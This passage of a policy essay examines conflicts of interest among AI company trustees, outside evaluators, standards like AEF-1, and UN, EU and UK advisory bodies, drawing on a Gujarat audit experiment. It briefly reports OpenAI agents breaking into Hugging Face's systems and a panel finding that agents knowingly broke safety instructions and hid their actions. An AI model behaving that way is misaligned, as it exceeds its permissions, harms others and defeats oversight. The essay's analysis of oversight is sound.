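Taking away someone's financial interest in a company removes one reason to favour it, and for people with billions at stake that reason may be the largest. But the agents in Moore and colleagues' study favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee, and a trustee who sees her job as helping Anthropic to succeed could favour the company in the same way. When Cuéllar became a trustee, Shah described the trustees' work as helping Anthropic to navigate a changing world. People who share a company's mission naturally talk this way, but the description fits an adviser better than someone meant to keep the company in check.

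Members also depend on the company for most of their information. A trustee who works two days a month has 24 days a year to follow the work of thousands of employees. She will mostly discuss the risks that management chooses to present, and may never learn which ones it left out. DeepMind's reviewers could commission audits, which partly addressed this problem. A trust or committee could go further by employing two or three technical staff of its own, with access to test results and a budget that the company can't cut during the year. These staff could be former employees of a developer and wouldn't need a vote, which would ease the shortage of people who have technical knowledge but own no shares.

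Short terms create another kind of dependence. Anthropic's trustees need their colleagues' votes every year to stay on, and the company has a say in choosing new trustees. A trustee who likes the role or its standing therefore has some reason not to object. A single five-year term, with removal only for serious misconduct, would make objecting easier, but it would also make a bad trustee harder to replace.

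Fried is more worried about what people with power and no stake might do. He argues that OpenAI's directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023, and that a structure has to work even when less congenial people take over. Shareholders at least lose money when they make a bad decision, but a trustee loses nothing by blocking a useful model out of excessive caution or approving a dangerous one to avoid a fight.

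OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is the best evidence of what directors without shares can do. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, a very powerful chief executive, owned no shares in the company. This may have made it easier for them to act, but it gave them no power over the employees whose work made the company valuable. The directors had to give way to employees who threatened to leave, many of whom expected to profit from their own shares. The directors had also explained very little in public, which made it hard for anyone to take their side.

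## Outside evaluators and who pays them

A trustee or director who doesn't want to rely on a company's own account of its models can turn to an outside evaluator. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what they would be allowed to see, or whom they would report to.

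### Three ways to fund an evaluator

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include several large foundations and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from people who work at frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing on the developers' models, both for evaluations and for its own research.

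*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, generally asks developers for the market rate because it thinks evaluation should grow into an ordinary industry. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and recuses staff with a financial interest in them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and that some decline.

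Transluce, another non-profit, accepts donations from developers' employees and publishes the share of its revenue they provide. In 2025, 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce may also take paid evaluation work if it discloses the payment, but it had done none by November 2026.

An evaluator on a fixed fee has no financial reason to prefer one result over another, but it still has a reason to want the next job. METR's approach avoids this problem. Transluce's funding raises a different worry, because it now assesses OpenAI while Anthropic's staff are its largest known group of donors from the industry. Those donors may well want Transluce to be tough on everyone, including their employer. If they don't, Transluce could lose up to a third of its income over a harsh report on Anthropic, but much less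 over one on OpenAI.

Both non-profits' rules have gaps. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if she worked there when she gave the money, so its published percentages would leave out someone who had resigned a month earlier and still held $10 million in shares. METR's ban covers employees but not investors. Its supporters include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, who has financed much of that fund's giving, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A reader who saw only the rule about employees would not expect this link to an Anthropic investor, though Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for years and nothing suggests that he wants lenient reports.

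### Depending on a company that doesn't pay

An evaluator can find another donor more easily than it can replace a developer's access, because only OpenAI can let someone test an unreleased OpenAI model and decide how long they get. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. Because there was so much material to read, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

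Developers may also control what evaluators publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing research. They also make the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor couldn't reveal the restrictions without permission. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Those are reasonable aims, but an assessor who knows the company must approve her report may leave out a criticism without being asked.

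METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of the companies had the right to approve the published report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But each could redact its own private information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

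Each company could also leave the project without explanation at any point before it approved the use of its information. If five companies joined such a project and the one with the weakest safeguards dropped out, the report would describe only the other four, and readers would not know there had been a fifth. Nothing indicates that this happened in METR's project, but the rule would have hidden it.

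METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions.

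This declaration is unusually candid, and it is useful because readers can see from it what is likely to be missing from METR's report, such as which of the four companies has the worst safeguards. But METR is also judging its own bias when it says that its conclusions still hold, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment judged their own bias poorly.

Between August and October 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR wasn't paid but again received free access and computing, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic could redact any private information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss,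 according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

These terms were better than the ones in May, because readers at least learned that most of the best evidence was missing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. That trust has some basis. METR had already found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, when Anthropic was about two weeks from selling shares to the public, METR wrote that the company's public August report understated how fast research was accelerating. An evaluator that always protected its access is unlikely to have published either criticism, though outsiders cannot tell which other criticisms it left out.

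### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, wrote the AEF-1 standard. The standard's independence rules cover financial control, ownership, employment and disclosure.

Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". METR should easily meet this requirement. A developer that buys a tenth of an evaluator's services probably doesn't control it either, but one that provides 80% of its revenue might, even if it owns no shares.

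Section 2.4(3) requires the evaluator to disclose any equity that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter on evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months, is stricter. It says that frontier developers should not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

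Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and Transluce wrote its policy to meet that requirement. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. Under section 2.4(5), they must state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors.

The metascientist Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum in late November. People involved with it replied by pointing him to AEF-1, and on 3 December he published a list of its loopholes. He is right that the employment question is too narrow, because it covers only current jobs. An evaluator who left OpenAI last month, or finished a consulting contract there, could truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation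 of GPT-4o, whose safety report lists him as a contributor. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report. Both moves were public, but readers of an evaluation shouldn't have to search for its authors' career histories.

The evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic worked on METR's November assessment. METR disclosed the talks in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman found out about them. The general duty in section 2.4 clearly covers job talks, so METR did what the standard requires. But a standard that relies on evaluators to volunteer such facts will work best with those who would disclose them anyway. Disclosure may also be too weak a remedy here. A US federal official who starts negotiating a job with a company has to step aside from decisions that affect it, unless she gets a waiver.

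Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 prevents control by the developer under assessment but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire said no, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire therefore has one developer as an investor and another as a client that might bid again. These interests may bias Goodfire in opposite directions, but that doesn't mean they cancel out. American heart associations have a sensible rule for this situation, which lets people with ties to a competing manufacturer join discussions of a treatment but not vote on the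 recommendations affected.

AEF-1 covers relatives' shares only if a spouse or dependant holds them directly. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then assesses the company. No question on the checklist would reveal this, although the general duty to disclose again should reveal it. Transluce's recusal rule has the same limit. Adding siblings and parents to the relatives covered would take one line, and the IESBA test of what a reasonable and informed outsider would think could cover close friends.

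Donors' holdings are harder to check. In the same invented example, the evaluator's father invests in the developer and also funds the evaluation through his charity. AEF-1 has no question about this either. A small non-profit can't investigate the finances of everyone who gives it $1,000, but it could ask anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its revenue whether they own shares in a frontier developer, and publish the answers.

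A question on a form would not deal with Bak-Coleman's objection about future access, because almost every evaluator hopes that developers will invite it back and would answer "Yes". METR's statement in May was more informative than a form could be, because it described specific decisions that this hope had influenced. Evaluators will continue to have this hope for as long as developers choose who evaluates them.

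More broadly, Bak-Coleman complains that the evaluators are too close to the industry and to one another. In his first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he notes that a METR board member used to advise Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another organisation he discusses, once advised OpenAI on policy and worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Such ties are normal in a young field and don't show that anyone softened a report, but they make agreement between two evaluators weaker evidence than it looks, because the two may share donors, former colleagues and assumptions.

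### The terms that developers offer

Anthropic's scaling policy bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can now veto the reviewers of the company's risk reports if the trust requested the review. For other evaluations, the company still decides which evaluators get access and how much.

In October Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level learn more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions and they can object in public. METR is at the top level. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's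 own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Starting a new partner with less access makes sense, but SecureBio is now judging a company that will then decide whether to move it up a level. Anthropic could remove the problem by stating in advance what SecureBio must do to move up, such as passing a security check, and letting someone else decide whether it has done so.

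Anthropic also plans to work with Faculty, a British AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies. This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the Forum's letter warns against. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a similar conflict at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company.

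On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's post describe their tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
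| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on internal models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, it can't publish what employees say, such as an engineer's casual remark that her team had skipped a safety test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

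Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, which could let it keep out known critics. The magazine declares an interest of its own, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But thezvi, who thinks OpenAI picked good assessors, also finds that their access falls well short of the "employee-level" access Sam Altman promised in September. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce's follow-up assessment, which would have broader access, depends on an agreement about next year, and a possible second study by METR depends on a further agreement about scope. Both organisations therefore have to report on OpenAI while hoping it will agree to further work.

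Embedded evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, employees who have watched the dispute may say less in interviews, especially if their employer arranged them. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, which would help.

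The law does little to change who chooses the evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits developers that sign the code to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is realistic in such a small field, but it relies on the developer's own search. It would be more convincing if the EU's AI Office kept a list of available evaluators and confirmed that nobody on it could do the job. The AI Office has already held a workshop on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need, which is the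 subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator.

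The state already required its most polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. Auditors needed a licence, which the regulator could revoke, and could audit the same plant only for a limited time. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer, and many charged so little that they can't have done the measurements properly.

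The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then visited a random sample of the plants without warning and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The other plants kept the old system, but the engineers measured pollution there too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements in both groups.

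Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

The better reports led the plants to pollute less, even though the limits and penalties stayed the same. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Emissions fell most at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear if the regulator learned the truth.

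Many auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time. They reported honestly when the researchers assigned and paid them, and falsely when the plants did. The difference therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which changes mattered most, because the plants got nearly all of them together. Random assignment might have done little without repeat measurements, which in turn might have done little if auditors had still needed to please the plants. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for the whole state.

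### What the experiment suggests for AI

Many people who want to fix AI evaluation start with how it is funded. A pooled fund would let developers pay for evaluations without choosing whom to pay. If each developer contributed 0.1% of its revenue, one with $50 billion a year would contribute $50 million. The fund would help Apollo, which wants market rates, and Transluce, which could rely less on funding from Anthropic's employees. But METR already refuses developers' money and says its working relationships still influenced its judgement calls. Gujarat's auditors didn't need the plants' goodwill to enter, because the law required the audit. In AI, developers control access, which gives them much of the influence over evaluators that the fee gave the plants in Gujarat. A pooled fund would therefore solve only part of the problem if each developer could still choose its evaluators.

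Assignment by a third party looks more valuable than pooled funding because it can remove evaluators' reason to please the developer. Suppose three evaluators are competing to assess one developer next year. If the developer chooses, the evaluator that wrote the most lenient report may improve its chances from one in three to two in three. If a public body draws lots, its chances stay at one in three whatever it wrote. The developer would have to accept whichever evaluator was drawn, on the same terms it would give any other, or the evaluators would still have a reason to please it.

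Choosing evaluators at random is harder with a handful of them than with Gujarat's many audit firms. Transluce would probably be ineligible to assess Anthropic, and Goodfire to assess either Anthropic or OpenAI. METR also needed weeks to understand Anthropic's internal data, and a new evaluator each year would have to repeat that work. Terms of two or three years would be a fair compromise, with the next evaluator drawn before the current one reports, so that the current one knows its report cannot win it another term.

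The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy, because nobody can check a forecast of how quickly AI research will accelerate by measuring again a week later, as an engineer can with a chimney. Much of an evaluation is easier to check. Under the same confidentiality rules, a second team could rerun a sample of the tests, reread some of the interview notes and see whether the redactions were justified. Even light checking could catch an evaluator who softens findings. If an evaluator softened one finding in each of five reports, a second team that checked a random fifth of all findings and always spotted a softened one would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching at least one.

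Licensing has attracted more political interest than any of this. Under the model that Kalkar and colleagues discuss, private verification organisations would need government approval to check AI systems. Licensing can exclude evaluators who are incompetent or owned by a developer. But Gujarat's auditors had licences when they reported 7% instead of 59%. If developers could choose among licensed verifiers, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient one, and the others might relax their standards to compete. A licensing law should therefore also specify who assigns the verifiers and who checks their work.

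Liability insurance would give insurers a financial reason to want accurate inspections, even if the developer doesn't want them. Boiler insurance is a good precedent. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV safety inspection bodies. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from experience, and the damage was limited. If a policy paid at most $1 billion and an AI disaster cost $100 billion, the insurer would bear only 1% of the loss and might tolerate far more risk than the public would. Insurance is better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as a model leaking customers' data, than to the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most.

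*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, concentrates on what auditors can see. It sets out four levels of assurance, from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Greater access would fix a real weakness, since six days on site is too short for a serious investigation and a developer can hide a lot from people who see only what it shows them. But Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution inside the chimney and still reported false numbers. Access lets an evaluator find the truth but doesn't give her a reason to report it. The proposal's rule against direct financial stakes is therefore essential, and it would be stronger if someone other than the developer also chose the auditor.

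Nobody has tested random assignment on AI developers, but a trial wouldn't need a new law. The companies that signed the White House document have already agreed to work with an outside evaluator. Two or three of them could let a university or a government institute pick the evaluator for their next risk report at random, pay into a common fund, and have a second team recheck a fifth of the findings. They could also use an evaluator of their own choice for the same report. If that evaluator was consistently more lenient than the one picked at random, the public would have its first direct measure of how much a company's choice of evaluator affects the findings.

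## Public bodies that advise on or test AI

A government institute that picked evaluators for developers would have its own conflicts of interest. Public bodies recruit from the same small pool of experts as developers and, like private evaluators, depend on developers for access. Many governments also want their AI industries to grow. Some officials face much stronger rules than private evaluators. In the United States, an official who works on a matter in which she has a financial interest can go to prison. The rules for experts who advise the United Nations are looser.

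### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Its 40 members write governments an annual summary of research on the benefits and risks of AI, as well as shorter briefs on urgent topics. The panel can't regulate anyone, so its influence depends on whether people trust it.

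The United Nations' *FAQ* says members have to "disclose all financial, professional, or personal interests that could create a conflict of interest". This covers more than most journal forms do, because it includes personal ties and has no minimum value. But members may first have to decide which of their interests "could create a conflict", as American researchers did under the 1995 rule.

The panel's members also have a UN legal status, "expert on mission", which comes with a promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel relies on this promise in the section on independence in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The promise helps when an employer or government tries to dictate a finding, but it does little about shareholdings, because members who own shares want the price to rise even if no one instructs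 them.

Seats on the panel are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members need income from elsewhere. When the secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed the 40 members in February 2026, he said they would be "independent of any government, company, or institution" (United Nations transcript). But Joëlle Barral leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory that uses AI for humanitarian and health work (SITA, *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*). Both may speak only for themselves on the panel, but few people would consider them independent of the companies that employ them.

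Governments can also be a source of conflicts of interest. When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI, Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Asking the expert about shareholdings would not have addressed that concern.

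Three UN bodies reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office (United Nations, *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*). Peter Kahl adds in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. The best time to assess declarations is before nomination, when a candidate can still sell her shares or withdraw.

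It is less clear who deals with conflicts that arise during the three-year term. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the founding resolution did not establish how the panel would set its rules of procedure, because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels left such rules, including those on conflicts, to a meeting of all their member governments. Before the resolution passed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. This limit is easy to check and still admits people with inside knowledge of the models, although three people with the same employer could dominate a small group.

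### What the UN published, and what it acknowledged

In March 2026 Guterres told the panel's first meeting that its independence was grounded in "conflict-of-interest safeguards" (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel's first report, in July, contained very little about what these safeguards were. It listed the donors for the work: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund.

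A week later, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel had published no declarations from individual members, and no amounts or conditions for the donations (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They say these omissions are not evidence of capture. They want the panel to copy the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They also want a standing committee on conflicts, with rules on recusal. Dignum declares that she served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, which if anything gives her a reason to want it to succeed.

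Better declarations wouldn't answer two of their objections. The July report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, but relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do. It also gives a lot of space to advanced models and catastrophic risks, which are the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. On Bero and Grundy's view, such research interests aren't conflicts of interest. The panel could answer both objections by explaining how it chose its topics and corrected for the developers' interest in their own results.

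Tucker and colleagues also worry that the panel's secretariat sits in the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote. The panel has partly dealt with this. The people who help draft its reports answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters, and the UN can't review or veto the findings.

On 21 September the panel released its first brief, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. OpenAI competes with Google and is closely tied to Microsoft, so two members' employers had an interest in how harshly the panel judged OpenAI. The announcement doesn't mention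 whether either member stepped aside.

Barral spoke for the panel at an event that day. When a reporter brought up a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, she replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). Her remark is poor evidence of bias, although an AI company would welcome it from a UN expert. The panel's two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also called for a calmer debate, and neither works for a big developer. The article also stated Barral's job, so readers could judge for themselves.

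Four days later Byline Times (2026), a British news outlet, reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the outlet exposed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The acknowledgement doesn't show that anyone's judgement was biased. If Kahl is right about the assessments before nomination, the UN may have known about some of these ties for months and dealt with them properly, but outsiders couldn't tell. If the UN had published the declarations in February, along with its decision on each conflict, a newspaper would have had much less to expose.

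Ties through funders are also the ones readers are least likely to find themselves. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to work on safer AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, was one of LawZero's early donors. This is a weaker tie than a job at a developer, and Bengio is not known for being lenient towards the industry. But a reader who wanted to weigh the tie would first have to look up LawZero's donors and then their investments.

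### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union also has a panel of scientists, with more power and stricter entry rules. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. If the panel suspects a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert, which may lead to an investigation. A Commission regulation adopted in March 2025 allows the panel up to 60 experts.

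Article 68 of the AI Act requires every expert to be able to show that she is independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Barral and Tadesse could hardly meet this requirement while they work for Google and Microsoft. Each expert must also draw up a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must set up procedures to manage and prevent conflicts.

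The independence test is harder to apply to people who aren't on a provider's payroll. Joan's options would presumably disqualify her, but if she had sold them, someone would still have to decide whether a job that ended 18 months ago compromised her independence. They would have to make the same decision about a professor whose laboratory uses free computing from a developer. A shareholder in a chip maker may have no tie to any provider but still gain when providers all expand. Outsiders can, however, read the declarations and object.

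The Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubts that the AI Office can manage such conflicts at all. The council's paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, and that developers will challenge the office's decisions in court if the panel doesn't look impartial. A similar challenge succeeded in March 2024, when the EU's highest court overturned a refusal to approve a drug for alcohol dependence because an expert who had advised on it had ties to a rival product.

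The ICCL is right about the legal risk, and that risk gives the Commission a strong reason to be strict. If a fine on a developer could fail because of one adviser's consulting contract, excluding that adviser is easier than having to defend her appointment. But excluding every academic who has had a grant from a technology company would remove many of the people who understand the models. A reasonable compromise would be to let academics with old or small grants serve, but have them recuse themselves from cases about the company that paid.

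Conflicts can arise from an expert's past work as well as from shares and grants. Bengio, who according to Kahl also sits on this panel, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If the AI Office asked the panel whether a developer that follows the code is doing enough about safety, he would be reviewing his own work. This conflict doesn't involve money, and it would be easy to avoid because dozens of other experts could answer instead.

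The test also applies only to the panel. The Commission hired consultancies to help organise the drafting of the code. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that some of these consultancies had commercial interests in AI. Consultants who summarise hundreds of comments for the drafters can influence the text even if they don't write it, so they should fill in the same declaration as the experts.

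### Britain's institute and its advisers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for the government. Its staff are civil servants who must declare outside interests that bear on their work, and their department decides how to handle those interests. The public doesn't normally see the declarations.

The AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because of their independence and "absence of conflicts of interest". That is fair with regard to pay, since no developer pays the institute's staff. But the article also describes evaluators as constructive partners to the developers, and the institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies. It therefore has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them. Its staff also can't easily be more independent than the government they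 work for. Ministers want to make Britain an "AI superpower", and Bicer (2026) reports that they held more than 200 meetings with Silicon Valley firms in less than two years.

The UK's AI Safety Institute began with a good precedent for handling conflicts of interest. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce that became the institute. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build AI models or tools for making them safe. The government announced this with his appointment, so the public learned about the conflict and the remedy together.

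It has been less open about its outside advisers. Kahl's article is about Bengio, who has held several roles connected with the British government at once. The article relies on two answers that ministers gave in the House of Lords.

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio. In April 2025 it gave notice that it would pay £720,000, without a competitive tender, to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. It chose Mila because the report needed writers who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. British procurement law required the government to assess conflicts of interest. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment, or at least a summary, the minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that the assessment exists.

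That assessment was about a contract, but the chair's influence went well beyond it. Bengio had authority over the report's scope and chose its writers and senior advisers. The climate panel makes no exceptions for people in such positions. Publishing a summary of Bengio's interests and how the government had dealt with them would have taken very little effort.

The second answer, in October 2026, was about the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's fund for research on making AI behave as intended. Bengio joined its advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the project had £27 million and was funding 60 projects, including one that he leads at LawZero. The minister said that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the board has no role in choosing individual grants. The minister did not answer the parts of the question about what interests the board's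 members declared and whether anyone stepped aside in the first round.

The size of the grant isn't suspicious. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, and the most LawZero can receive is about 50% more than that. The money goes to LawZero for staff and overheads, and the government announced the grant openly. Keeping the board out of decisions on individual grants was also right.

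The board's members guide the direction of the research, and the government published its first call for applications on the day it announced the board. It is still unclear whether the members had seen a draft, which the minister could easily have clarified. The first round was a problem only if they had, because one of them could then have influenced which topics the fund would favour and applied for money to study them.

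Kahl objects that each institution checks its own decision, whether that is a contract, a grant or an appointment, and nobody has to show that they considered how an expert's roles affect each other. He doesn't accuse Bengio of anything. He suggests only that each institution consider the other roles that bear on its own work, and he doesn't want an international supervisor of experts. Experts could make these checks much easier by keeping one public list of their posts, grants and donors, which every institution could use in place of separate forms.

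### Former ministers

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak founded the AI Security Institute's predecessor. He later became a paid adviser to Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Former ministers in Britain are supposed to seek advice before they take a job within two years of leaving office. Acoba, the committee that gave the advice, warned that Sunak's role could offer Anthropic "unfair access and influence". It barred him from lobbying the government for the company, according to Bicer. Sunak said his work would be internal and that he would give his earnings from Anthropic and from a similar role at Microsoft to charity.

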